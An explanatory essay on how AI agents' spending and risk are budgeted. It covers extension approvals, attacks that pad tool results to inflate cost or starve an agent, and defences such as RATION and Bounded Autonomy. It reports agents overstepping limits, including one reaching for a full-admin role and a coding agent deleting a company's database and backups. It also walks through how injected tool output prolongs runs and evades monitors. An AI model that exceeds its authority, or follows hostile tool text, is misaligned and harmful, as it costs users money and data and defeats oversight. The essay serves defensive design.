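The idea applies well to people who deploy agents, because they remember how their last request went. In a survey that Lichtenberg cites, 68% of US companies said that at least some of their AI projects had gone over budget in the past year, and a third said this happened "mostly or always". Teams in those companies could reasonably expect someone to cover the next overrun, though the survey doesn't show whether that expectation led them to spend more.

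This reasoning applies less well to the agents themselves. A model has no earnings or job to protect, and it retains nothing between runs, so an extension in one run can't change what it expects in the next unless its prompt or stored notes mention that people usually approve extensions. Training could have a similar effect if it rewards finished tasks regardless of the resources used. The agents that Lamb and colleagues trained on success alone did worse within a budget than agents trained to respect one, which fits this explanation. But none of the experiments described earlier tested whether agents use resources more freely when they expect an extension. Until someone tests this, it seems sensible to tell an agent how to request an extension but not how often people approve one.

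### Why an agent might seek more resources

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that most goals give a capable agent a reason to acquire resources. An agent proving a theorem can search for longer with more computing power, and one selling shoes can advertise more with more money. Neither agent needs to value resources for their own sake. Omohundro expected this tendency to appear unless designers deliberately counteracted it.

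The main objection is that the argument assumes an agent that consistently pursues a goal it can always achieve a little better. If an agent's goal is to repair one program for at most $10, an eleventh dollar doesn't help, because the limit is part of the goal. Today's models also learn many competing tendencies in training, including a tendency to follow instructions, so a reason to acquire resources may have little influence on what they do. This objection is weaker for an agent whose training rewarded only finished tasks, because that training didn't reward staying within the limit.

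Developers have documented agents extending their own limits. These cases don't establish that agents have a general drive to do so, because an agent may exceed its authority simply by trying too hard to finish a task. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent that had to set up read-only access to billing data and tried to use a role with full administrative control. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes several other incidents to "overeager" agents and says the company doesn't currently see agents pursuing their own goals in practice, though Anthropic is judging its own models here. Under either explanation, an agent should not be able to change its own budget.

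### RATION's growing thresholds

In *RATION*, Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) built a system mainly to protect agents from prompt injection. It raises some of its limits automatically.

Before a run, a language model extracts any limits from the user's request, such as an approved email recipient or a maximum of $200 per transfer. RATION then adds limits based on records of similar tasks, including a list of permitted tools and three thresholds: one for all tool calls, one for calls that change data or contact a third party, and one for tokens. Each threshold is the 95th percentile of the corresponding count in past runs without an attack. In one example, the token threshold is 17,000.

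RATION blocks any call that breaks a limit from the user's request or uses a tool that isn't on the list of allowed tools. If a call would exceed a threshold, RATION holds it and asks the agent to reread the request and decide whether it needs the action. It then multiplies the threshold by 1.5, and the agent may propose the same call again. After five interventions, the threshold is about 7.6 times its original value, so the 17,000-token threshold has risen to about 129,000. It passes 100 times its original value after only 12 interventions.

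Du and colleagues chose this rule so that RATION wouldn't keep interrupting an agent at the same level of activity. One in twenty legitimate past runs exceeded each threshold, so a hard stop would end many legitimate runs. Their tests were also fully automated, so there was nobody to ask. For interactive use, they expect the software to show a user which rule the agent triggered and let the user decide whether the agent continues.

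In tests on four sets of tasks with planted attacks, RATION reduced the share of successful attacks on DTap, the hardest set, from 38.7% to 16.5%, and the agents completed slightly more of their tasks. On the other three sets, at most 1.4% of attacks succeeded.

The growing thresholds account for little of this improvement. On AgentDyn, another of the four sets, the limits taken from users' requests cut the rate of successful attacks from 53.7% to 9.1%. Adding the list of tools lowered it to 5.9%, and adding the thresholds lowered it to 1.4%, but the thresholds also reduced the share of tasks that agents completed under attack from 63.6% to 57.3%. On the telecom part of DTap, 6.4% of attacks succeeded with or without the thresholds.

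RATION also helped when a web service rejected an agent's requests because of a rate limit. In these cases, 11.1% of unprotected runs did something unsafe, such as searching more widely than the user had authorised. No runs with RATION did, but judging by the percentages, there may have been as few as 18 runs.

RATION never raises a limit that the user stated. If the user allows three emails, the software blocks the fourth however often the agent proposes it. RATION does raise its statistical alarm thresholds, but nobody agreed to those as a maximum. A $10 spending budget increased the same way would reach about $76 after five interventions, with only the agent's judgement as a check.

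### The case for automatic extension

Escalation takes time, which matters most when nobody is watching. According to Anthropic, the company Nuro runs research agents overnight and has finished changes ready for review by morning. If one of those agents stops at 1 a.m. because it needs another $4, and nobody looks until 9 a.m., the company loses eight hours of work. Delay also matters when a task is urgent. If an outage costs $500 an hour, waiting half an hour for someone to approve $4 costs $250.

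Escalation is also pointless if the approver agrees to everything. There is good evidence that many people do this with other requests from agents. The usual explanation is approval fatigue, which means that they receive so many requests that they stop reading them. Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission requests, but the rate alone doesn't prove much because most of those actions are probably harmless. Anthropic also paid 1,053 testers to work with Claude Code and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it only 13.6% of the time, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

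The testers worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also published the result to support auto mode, in which a separate model reviews the agent's actions. That model blocked 89% of the same commands.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them, usually because the user had turned on automatic approval. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping the review under time pressure. Many tools also have an "always allow" button. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that every click on it permanently widens what the agent may do, which is the equivalent, for permissions, of silently expanding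 a budget.

But fatigue can't be the whole explanation. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task. People who had to approve every action allowed those seven 40% of the time. Another group set rules in advance and received only 10.9 approval requests on average, but they approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. For a $25 airport lounge pass, the two groups' approval rates were 32% and 61%, respectively.

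The comparison isn't entirely fair, because each person's rules determined which requests they saw, and Yan assigned all later recruits to the group with rules. Still, asking people less often clearly didn't make them strict.

People may also consider some kinds of request more carefully than others. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but refuse only 3% of its permission requests. A request for more money is closer to a plan than to a routine command, so people may consider it more carefully if it is rare and explains what the money is for. None of these studies tested budget extensions.

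### Extensions with a person still in charge

For overnight or urgent work, a person can approve a further amount, or tranche, in advance. For instance, the agent gets $10 now and another $4 if it has passed at least 80% of its tests when the first $10 runs out. The runtime checks the test results itself rather than relying on the agent's report. The person has agreed to a total of $14, but unlike with an unconditional $14 budget, a run that isn't making progress doesn't receive the last $4.

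Getting people to decide in advance is difficult. Yan's participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most of the decisions for later. A company may have to supply sensible default conditions.

Any automatic rule also needs an outer limit that the rule can't raise. If Jenkins's wallet had started with $1,000 and allowed at most two refills a month, he could have lost no more than $3,000 that month. The outer limit is the real budget, so it should be an amount the person can afford to lose.

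The number of requests needs a limit because an agent that keeps asking will eventually get a bad request approved. Suppose an approver wrongly accepts 40% of bad requests, and each decision is independent. After five requests, the chance of at least one approval is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. Claude Code's auto mode similarly limits repeated attempts. After three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, it stops the agent and asks the user, or ends the run if it has no way to ask. For budget extensions, one or two requests seem enough, because each failed extension makes the next one less likely to succeed.

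If nobody answers a request for more budget, the run should remain stopped. Otherwise, an agent could get more money by asking while everyone is asleep. Tasks that are dangerous to stop, such as the server-room cooling, are an exception. Naming a second approver shortens the wait.

None of these measures will make an inattentive approver pay attention. A separate model could reject the worst requests before a person sees them. Anthropic's reviewing model sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. That feature is worth copying, but the model still missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had recognised the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. A model like this can therefore help to refuse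 extensions, but it shouldn't decide that a person would have agreed to one.

Official guidance has begun to address the quality of human approval. IMDA, Singapore's government authority for information technology and media, recommends requiring human approval at significant points, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions, and regularly auditing whether human oversight still works. Budget exhaustion would be a natural addition to those points. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, tells organisations to anticipate what could go wrong and maintain visibility of their agents. One of those agencies, CISA (2026), lists gaps in accountability among the risks, and an extension that no named person approved creates such a gap.

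A company could audit its approvers by occasionally sending them a request they should refuse and recording what they do. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes monitoring for careless approvals and removing incentives to approve by default. An approver whose only target is finished tasks has such an incentive, which the company can reduce by deducting each extension from the approver's own budget.

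### What an extension request must state

A message such as "Budget exhausted. Allow $4 more?" doesn't give a person enough information to decide. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that, for approvals in general, the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. The stop report supplies much of the missing information. In the table, the agent that was moving a million customer records asks to continue.

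| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Amount and new total | 68,000 more tokens, for a total of 168,000; about three more hours of the rented machine, or $12 |
| Earlier requests | None |
| Progress and evidence | 600,000 records moved; the runtime's count of both databases confirms it |
| Why the budget ran out | The estimate ignored the cost of resending a growing record |
| What has changed | The agent will start again from a short summary |
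| Remaining work and basis for the estimate | 400,000 records, at the same average cost per record as before |
| Chance of success | How many similar runs finished after reaching this point |
| Effects that can't be undone | Deleting records from the old database |
| Result of a refusal | Records stay in two databases; the machine still costs $4 an hour |
| Cheaper alternative | An engineer finishes the move with an ordinary script |
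| Approver and deadline | The named person and a deputy; no answer by 17:00 means no |

The 68,000 tokens consist of 60,000 for the work and 8,000 to restore the stopping reserve. Without those 8,000, the agent would have only 2,000 tokens for its next stop.

As with the stop report, the runtime should fill in the counts, costs and earlier requests. Whoever reviews the request should compare the agent's estimate of the remaining work with past runs, because Lin and colleagues found that models usually underestimate what they still need. The reviewer should look most closely at the explanation of why the budget ran out. If the agent can't name a cause, or nothing has changed since the stop, it will probably use up the extra money without finishing, as it did the original budget.

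An approval should cover only the amounts in the request and expire if the agent doesn't use them. It shouldn't grant the agent any new permissions, so the data owner still has to approve the switch to the new database. Approving more tokens also doesn't allow the agent to take more risk, which needs a separately recorded exception.

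## Attacks that burn or exploit a budget

Attackers can also deliberately exhaust an agent's budget. Some try to make the victim pay for useless work (cost inflation, or denial of wallet). Others try to use up a budget so that useful work stops (starvation). A cap limits cost inflation but can make starvation easier. For example, an attacker who wastes $50 would shut down an agent with a $50 daily cap until the next day, while an agent with no cap would keep working.

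OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, covers both aims under "unbounded consumption". *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* defines this as an application letting users run a language model excessively and without control, which can lead to financial loss or loss of service. It describes denial of wallet as an attacker sending a large number of operations to a service that pays for each use. OWASP (2026) published a new edition of the list in August. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, the new edition still includes unbounded consumption, and its third-ranked risk is "excessive agency", which concerns what a developer allows a system to do.

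The 2025 description fits a chatbot better than an agent, because someone attacking an agent doesn't have to be a user or send many requests. One ordinary request from an honest user can be enough if the agent reads something the attacker controls.

### How a tool result can prolong a run

An attacker can exploit the fact that the runtime resends the whole record at every turn. If the opening text has P tokens and each result has T tokens, N model calls send a total of

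N × P + N × (N − 1) / 2 × T

input tokens, leaving out the model's own answers. With an opening text of 3,000 tokens, 20 calls and results of 500 tokens, the total is 155,000. If a hostile tool returns 5,000 tokens each time, it is 1.01 million. If the results also persuade the agent to make 40 calls, it is 4.02 million, 26 times the original figure. An attacker can also prompt the model to write longer answers, which usually cost more per token.

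Each of these calls can look normal because the result has the right format and subject, and legitimate tools also suggest looking at another page. The model chooses whatever seems useful next and doesn't normally add up the cost. A filter that searches for forbidden instructions may find none, and the agent may complete the task, so the user may notice nothing until the bill arrives. An accidental loop makes the record grow in the same way, but an attacker can keep the loop looking productive.

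Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, measured the effect in 243 runs across six model families. Among the sessions with a known price, 69 attacks cost an average of $0.82, about 59 times the $0.014 average for nine normal sessions. The most expensive attack cost $3.40.

The headline figure of 14,293 is much higher because it compares all the input in a session with the input of its first call, so any long session would score highly. The ratio of 59 is more useful, though nine normal sessions is a very small sample. The dollar amounts leave out caching discounts, which apply to the kind of repeated text these attacks produce. In separate tests that included the discounts, keeping tool results in full cost only 21–36% more than deleting or shortening them.

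*Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks that increased the number of tokens models generated by 65 to 658 times. In the most extreme case, the average rose from 87 tokens to 57,255. At $10 per million tokens, that raises the cost from about a tenth of a cent to 57 cents. The multiple is so large partly because the original tasks needed so few tokens. The same number of extra tokens would only double the output of a task that normally needs 57,000. The agents still completed most of their tasks, and standard filters rarely flagged the attacks.

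### One shared budget and separate allowances

Suppose a company's support agent has a budget of $100 a day. On a normal day, 300 customers send one request each, and each request costs $0.25, so the company spends $75. One morning, before any customers write in, an attacker sends 30 requests designed to cost $3 each. These use up $90, and the remaining $10 pays for only 40 customers' requests.

A limit of $2 per account would prevent this, unless the attacker opens 50 accounts. In that case, the company can reserve $75 for existing customers and leave $25 for new accounts. The table is based on the assumption that 30 of the 300 honest customers are new.

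| Arrangement | Attacker's accounts | Attacker spends | Honest customers served |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared budget | 1 | $90 | 40 |
| At most $2 per account | 1 | $2 | 300 |
| At most $2 per account | 50 | $100 | 0 |
| At most $2 per account, with $75 set aside for existing customers | 50 | $25 | 270 |

A limit per account restricts what each account can take, but the other accounts may still be left with nothing. Setting money aside for them prevents this, although the new customers still lose out in this example. The company could protect new customers by making accounts harder to open in bulk, for instance by requiring a payment card.

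OWASP recommends quotas on the number of requests from each source. In the example, such a quota would have to be very strict to help, because the attacker's 30 requests are less than a tenth of the day's traffic. The quota should also count cost.

Limits may come from the model provider, the company, the developer and the user. Zhang and colleagues recommend applying the tightest one and letting people with less authority lower a limit they inherit, but not raise it.

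### Charging the work to its source

Charging each user separately is unfair when the user is not the attacker. Suppose an honest customer asks the agent to compare three suppliers, and one supplier's website returns pages of padding. The agent uses up the customer's $2 budget reading the padding, at no cost to the attacker.

The runtime can reduce this problem by also giving each website or tool a token allowance. If a website's 5,000-token result goes to the model in 20 later calls, the runtime counts 100,000 tokens against the website. With an allowance of 60,000 tokens, the runtime would shorten or remove the text after 12 calls, and the agent could continue with the other two suppliers.

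It is much harder to count the further work a source triggers against that source's allowance. If text from the website leads the agent to consult another tool, the results count against the other tool's allowance, because the runtime can't reliably tell which text influenced the model's choice. An attacker could use up a legitimate tool's allowance this way and get the tool blocked. Allowances by source therefore work best against padding, and the run still needs an overall cap.

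### Limits on repetition and growth

A runtime can block an agent that keeps making the same call. An attacker can get around this by changing the request slightly each time or spreading the work over several tools.

A limit on the number of steps is harder to avoid, but it also stops legitimate work. In one setting, Zhang and colleagues allowed five consecutive turns with tool calls. This limit interrupted all 60 of the legitimate 8- to 12-step runs they checked, each at the sixth turn. When they changed the rule to account for how fast the record was growing, it interrupted none.

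They also tested a direct check on input growth. At its middle setting, the check stops a run if the input grows by more than 10,000 tokens between two calls, or by more than 2,000 tokens and three times the size of the first input. It gave two false alarms in 1,050 normal runs. Together with limits on input size, tool calls and dollars, it stopped all 41 recorded attacks in the main test.

Recorded attacks can't adapt to a defence, so the researchers also built seven sequences to test the thresholds, most of them designed to avoid the growth check. The other limits caught those, and the most expensive sequence reached $0.105 under a $0.10 cap. An attacker who knows the thresholds can therefore use up most of a budget but can't go far beyond it.

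The runtime can also shorten old results. Deleting them entirely removes too much, and agents then completed only 2 of 12 tasks that required earlier information. When ordinary code replaced the old results with short lists of facts, agents completed 10 of the 12 with one provider and 11 with another.

In another test by Zhang and colleagues, this time without an attacker, agents finished 13 of 24 legitimate tasks under a fixed cap of $0.10. They finished 22 when the runtime raised the cap to $0.13 or $0.16 after checking that they had reached certain milestones. Some of that gain may come from the extra money, since the researchers didn't test a fixed cap of $0.16. The milestone checks still help against an attacker, because the cap stays at $0.10 for a run that only produces padding.

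### Bounded Autonomy

In *Bounded Autonomy*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) combine many of these measures in one system. They assume that the attacker can manipulate anything the agent reads from outside, including tool results, documents, database records and error messages, but can't change the operator's own control software, which they call the Host.

The Host is the system's trust anchor, the part whose records everything else relies on. It keeps the budget and the task plan out of the agent's reach. To decide whether a step is complete, it checks records in the business application, such as orders, and ignores any claim of success from the agent or a tool. The protection fails if an attacker can falsify the application records that the Host checks.

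Before a run, the Host loads a fixed plan of subtasks. Each subtask gets an allowance of tokens only once, after the Host has confirmed the subtasks it depends on, so an agent can't get more by retrying or renaming a subtask. The allowance is

1.02 × the larger of (reference need, highest possible cost of the first call).

The reference need comes from the upper end of what subtasks used in earlier runs without attacks. If the reference need is 40,000 tokens and the first call could use 20,000, the subtask gets 40,800.

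Every model and tool call then goes through a gateway inside the Host. The gateway uses the reservation method described earlier and refuses any call that the subtask's allowance can't cover. It also checks the result and any side effects before the agent sees the result. If the gateway withholds a result, the text never enters the record, so the company doesn't pay to send it again.

The gateway freezes a subtask that exhausts its allowance, repeats identical calls or errors, or makes no progress. A frozen subtask can continue only with tokens from a recovery pool, which holds 10% of the run's total. The whole run shares this pool, which can't be refilled, and may make at most three recovery attempts. For each attempt, the Host gives the agent a fresh record that leaves out withheld material. A run is also limited to 100 model calls, 400 tool calls and 35 minutes.

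Chen and colleagues tested the system on 127 simulated tasks, mostly customer service for businesses such as airlines and shops. The comparison agent had the same plan and step limit, but no allowances, gateway or recovery pool. The table shows the results for the Qwen3.8-Flash model under the strongest version of each attack.

| Attack | Mean tokens without the defence | Mean tokens with it | Change in success with the defence |
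|---|---|---|---|
| None | 179,400 | 179,800 | None (76% in both cases) |
| Padding, added up to four times | 274,700 | 212,800 | −14 points (57% to 43%) |
| One tool result with 512 KiB of padding | 912,800 | About 211,000 | −3 points |
| Four false timeout errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | +5 points (43% to 48%) |

The defence adds almost no overhead when there is no attack, and it works very well against a single huge result but less well against repeated padding. Under repeated padding, dividing the tokens by the success rate gives about 482,000 tokens per completed task without the defence and 495,000 with it, so the company pays less per run but no less per completed task. The defence largely replaced cost inflation with starvation. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it also saved tokens under all three attacks but lowered the success rate under the strongest padding and timeout attacks.

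The recovery pool kept success rates much higher. Averaged over all attack strengths, the success rate with Qwen was 58% under repeated padding, 64% under huge results and 55% under false timeouts. Without recovery, these rates fell to 21%, 23% and 31%. Recovery attempts used less than 40% of the pool's tokens under each attack, so a small protected amount can allow many interrupted tasks to finish.

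These attacks followed a fixed script with at most four injections per run, so the results don't show how well the defence would work against an attacker who studies it. The design also needs a task that someone can divide into steps in advance and a trustworthy record of when each step is done. A refund meets both requirements, but an open-ended research question usually meets neither.

### Money for monitoring and stopping

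Monitoring also costs money if a second language model reads the agent's actions. If the monitor shares the agent's budget, an attacker who exhausts that budget also disables the monitor. The monitor therefore needs its own budget, and the agent must not be able to spend from that budget or from the stopping reserve. The recovery pool in Bounded Autonomy can't replace either because it is meant for resuming work, and a run that has used it up still has to close its open actions.

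An attacker can also try to exhaust the monitor's budget. At four characters per token, 512 KiB of padding is about 131,000 tokens, all of which are charged to that budget if the monitor reads the whole text. If the monitor's budget runs out, the runtime should stop the agent, because otherwise an attacker could remove the supervision by making it expensive. But this rule also gives the attacker another way to stop the agent.

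Simple checks avoid most of this cost. Chen and colleagues' gateway detects loops with fixed rules and no model calls, and the four checks by Zhang and colleagues typically take about four microseconds in total. Fixed rules can't judge whether an action makes sense, though, so some companies will still want a model as a monitor. The runtime can limit the monitor's cost by cutting long results to a maximum length. It has to give the agent the same shortened text, or an attacker could hide instructions in the part the monitor never reads.

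## How a risk budget differs from a resource budget

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports founder Jer Crane's account that the deletion took nine seconds and one call to Railway, the company's cloud provider. An agent that spends all night reading a million tokens of public documentation uses far more resources but may endanger nothing.

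A resource cap can't replace a limit on harm, because a cap low enough to rule out one harmful call would rule out every call. A risk budget limits estimated harm. Each action uses up part of it, as with a resource budget, but treating risk exactly like money leads to serious mistakes.

### Why good luck earns no refund

*CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026), a proposed system for monitoring AI risk, defines risk as expected harm, which is the sum of each possible harm's size multiplied by its probability. If deleting an old folder has a 1% chance of destroying files worth $10,000, and could do no other harm, the risk is $100. Unlike a token count, risk cannot be observed directly, so the system has to infer it from the AI's behaviour.

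Such estimates can miss the most important fact. Landymore, in *Claude Deleted a Company's Entire Database*, reports that the PocketOS agent used an access token with broad powers that nobody at the company knew about. Anyone estimating the risk of the agent's routine task beforehand would probably have put it far too low. (Crane's account relies heavily on the agent's own explanation of what it did, so the details are uncertain.)

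After a model call, the runtime can return whatever part of the reserved cost wasn't used, but it shouldn't return reserved risk when an action turns out to be harmless. Suppose an agent has a risk budget of $500, and each folder deletion has a 1% chance of destroying something valuable. If the runtime reserved $100 for each deletion and returned it whenever nothing went wrong, the agent could keep deleting folders until that happened, which would take 100 attempts on average.

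According to Landymore, Railway restored all of PocketOS's data, but Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports that several months of it could not be fully recovered. Even a complete recovery would have been lucky, and it wouldn't make the deletion safe. Harmless outcomes can justify a lower risk estimate for similar actions in future, but a single one is very weak evidence.

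### What an exhausted risk budget should block

When the token budget runs out, the agent can't make another model call, however harmless. An exhausted risk budget should block further risky actions but may leave harmless ones open. The agent that was moving customer records, for example, could still count the records and write its report.

In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a survey of agents that run computer networks, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) similarly separate tools that only read from tools that can make changes. They also require checks that the agent can't bypass, such as approvals and rules for reversing a change.

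Whether an action reads or writes data is only a rough guide to its risk. An agent that reads medical records may later reveal them, and a web page it reads may contain hidden instructions. Some writes, such as making a backup, reduce risk, so blocking every write could leave the data in more danger.

### When risks add up

Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, each with a 0.1% chance of causing harm. A rule known as Boole's inequality, or the union bound, gives an upper limit on the chance that at least one of them does:

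P(at least one harm) ≤ P(harm 1) + P(harm 2) + … + P(harm 100) = 100 × 0.1% = 10%.

This holds however the harms are related. The chance is exactly 10% if no two can happen together. If the actions are independent, it is slightly lower, because the sum counts cases with two or more harms more than once:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

Now suppose all 100 actions rely on the same customer list, which has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, and nothing else can go wrong. If the list is wrong, all 100 actions cause losses. At $1,000 per action, the company has a 0.1% chance of losing $100,000 and otherwise loses nothing. The expected loss is $100 in all three cases, because expected losses add up whether or not the actions are related.

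Shared causes are likely with AI agents, since copies of one model with the same instructions may all make the same mistake. They can also defeat a safeguard such as a backup. If a database and its backup each have a 0.1% chance of being lost in a year, and the losses are independent, the chance of losing both is one in a million. If one mistake can delete both, that chance can be as high as one in a thousand. Techzine reports that PocketOS's backups were on the same storage volume as the database, so deleting the volume deleted both.

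The sum can also be too low if someone estimates each action's risk in isolation. Deleting either the original or the backup does little harm while the other exists, but an agent that deletes both loses the data. The union bound still holds, but the estimate for the second deletion has to take the first into account.

### Chance constraints

A chance constraint limits the probability that a whole plan fails. If that limit is Δ, and the individual steps have limits δ₁, δ₂ and so on, the union bound guarantees the overall limit as long as

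δ₁ + δ₂ + … ≤ Δ.

*Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2014) compares dividing up a risk limit to allocating a resource. In its example, a racing driver may have at most a 0.1% chance of hitting a wall. Driving close to the wall saves time at a corner but not on a straight, so a good driver takes most of the risk at the corners. Similarly, an agent could save its risk budget for the one deletion its task requires and avoid optional ones.

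Dividing the limit this way can make a plan more cautious than necessary. Ono and colleagues calculate that if the steps are independent and Δ is 1%, the true chance of failure is about 0.99%, so little of the allowance is wasted. But if N steps with equal limits always fail together, the true chance is at most Δ/N. Ono and colleagues expect most practical problems to be closer to the independent case, whereas *Collision Probabilities for Continuous-Time Systems Without Sampling* (2020) warns that adding up risks over time can be severely conservative. Both can be right, because the result depends on how finely one divides the time. A drone flying beside a wall is in almost the same danger from one tenth of a second to the next, so adding up the risk from each tenth counts the same danger many times.

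A risk budget must not reset after each success. If the runtime renews a 1% allowance for failure after every successful action, an agent that uses the full allowance each time has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of at least one failure in 100 independent actions.

A chance constraint doesn't limit the size of a failure, so a 1% chance of losing $100 uses as much of the allowance as a 1% chance of losing $10 million. Separate limits for different harms reduce this problem. In one flight plan that Ono and colleagues describe, the passengers accept a 1% chance of missing a stop or arriving late, but only a 0.0001% chance of entering a storm or a no-fly zone.

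### Constrained Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process is a mathematical model of acting in steps. At each step, the agent chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state with a probability that depends on its current state and action. A constrained Markov decision process also gives each step a cost, c₁, c₂ and so on. The aim is to get the highest expected reward while keeping the expected total cost within a limit d:

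E[c₁ + c₂ + …] ≤ d.

According to *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025), this is the most common kind of constraint in safe reinforcement learning, which trains agents through rewards while trying to limit harm.

A risk budget limits the average over many runs, so a single run can exceed the limit. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes an industrial process with a maximum safe temperature, where the constraint still allows an individual run to overheat. In a small example from *ProSh* (2025), the limit on expected cost is 0.5. The best permitted policy chooses between two actions with equal probability and has an expected cost of exactly 0.5, but one of its possible paths has a higher cost.

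Chemingui, Fan and colleagues (2026) object in *SteinGate* that an average lets many safe runs offset a rare catastrophe. If the limit is an average loss of $100 per run, an agent could lose $100,000 in one run out of 1,000 and nothing in the others. The limit restricts how often a loss that large can happen, but it doesn't cap the loss in any one run. A loss of $100 million could still happen once in a million runs.

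If a run with any failure costs 1 and a run without one costs 0, the expected cost is the probability of failure, so a limit on expected cost becomes a chance constraint. Ono and colleagues argue that limiting expected cost can't strictly limit the probability of failure, which is true when the cost measures money or damage instead. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents expected-cost limits and chance constraints as versions of one general problem.

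Chemingui and colleagues' method focuses more on the worst runs, but it treats every run over the limit as equally bad. With a $100 limit, it would treat a $101 loss the same as a $100,000 loss.

### Value at risk and expected shortfall

Banks often measure risk by value at risk, which is the most they could lose outside the worst cases. A 95% value at risk of $1,000 means that the loss is more than $1,000 in at most 5% of cases. The measure doesn't depend on how large the losses in those cases are, so a 4% chance of losing $1 million can have a 95% value at risk of zero.

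Value at risk can also rise when someone combines two risks. Suppose a company makes two independent loans of $100, each with a 4% chance of default, and recovers nothing if the borrower defaults. Each loan has a 95% value at risk of zero, because it loses nothing 96% of the time. The chance that at least one defaults is

1 − 0.96² = 7.84%.

This is above 5%, so the two loans together have a value at risk of $100. If two sub-agents each made one such loan, each would appear to use none of a risk budget measured this way, but together they would exceed a limit of $50.

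Expected shortfall avoids this by averaging the losses in the worst 5% of cases. For one loan, four-fifths of those cases are defaults, so the expected shortfall is $80. For both loans, it is

(0.16% × $200 + 4.84% × $100) / 5% = $103.20,

because both default in 0.16% of cases, and cases with one default make up the rest of the worst 5%. The result is less than $80 + $80. This holds in general, because combining risks never gives a higher expected shortfall than the sum of the parts, even if the losses share a cause. A company can therefore divide an expected-shortfall budget among its agents and know that the total will hold, provided the estimates are right.

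Expected shortfall still doesn't cap the largest loss. A $1,000 limit on 95% expected shortfall allows a 0.005% chance of losing $1 million. Expected shortfall is also hard to estimate, since only five out of 100 recorded runs fall into the worst 5%.

The table applies these measures to the earlier example of 100 actions, each with a 0.1% chance of losing $1,000.

| Measure | No two losses together | Independent losses | One shared cause |
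|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of any loss | 10% | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| Expected total loss | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| 95% value at risk | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| 95% expected shortfall | $1,000 | $1,096 | $2,000 |

A company that limits only the chance of any loss, for instance to 1%, would reject the independent actions and accept the ones that could lose $100,000 at once. A limit on value at risk could lead to the same choice, and a limit on expected loss wouldn't distinguish between them. Of these four measures, only expected shortfall ranks the shared cause as the worst. When an agent could cause a very large loss, it makes sense to also limit the largest possible loss, for example by restricting how many records the agent can reach.

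### Privacy budgets

Differential privacy is a way of publishing statistics with random noise added, so that the results reveal little about any one person. NIST, the US standards agency, describes it as quantifying the privacy risk to people whose information is in a dataset. NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) is a guide to checking claims of differential privacy.

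The privacy loss has the symbol ε (epsilon). Take two databases that are identical except for one person's record. For any set of possible results R, the basic definition requires that

P(R from one database) ≤ e^ε × P(R from the other).

With ε = 0.1, including a person's record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 1.11. The smaller ε is, the less anyone can learn about that person from the result.

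If the software answers two questions about the same data, with losses ε₁ and ε₂, the combined loss is at most ε₁ + ε₂. A budget of 1 therefore allows ten questions at 0.1 each, which limits the overall factor to e, or about 2.7. This composition theorem holds even if someone chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers.

The privacy budget has a firmer basis than most risk budgets because the software adds the noise itself, so the designer can prove a limit on privacy loss before anyone queries the data. No comparable theorem exists for an agent that sends emails or deletes files.

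As with other risks, good luck doesn't restore the budget, so an answer that happens to reveal nothing still uses up its share. A new month doesn't restore it either, because the earlier answers remain public. The parameter ε limits only what people can learn from the results, so it doesn't measure the harm they could do with that information.

### Error budgets

In site reliability engineering, Google's approach to keeping online services running, an error budget is the number of failures a service may have in a given period. In *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018), a game service aims to answer 99.9% of requests successfully. If it receives a million requests in four weeks, its budget is 1,000 errors.

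When the service exceeds this budget, the team halts all changes except security fixes and repairs of the most urgent problems, but the game keeps running. Thurgood estimates that changes cause roughly 70% of outages, so the policy stops the riskiest activity and lets the rest continue, which is what should happen when a risk budget runs out.

In other ways, an error budget behaves more like a resource budget. It counts failures that have already happened, so nobody has to estimate probabilities. A release with a one-in-ten chance of causing a long outage uses none of the budget if it goes well. The budget also refills. According to Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services*, the freeze ends when the service has regained enough of its budget or a new month begins.

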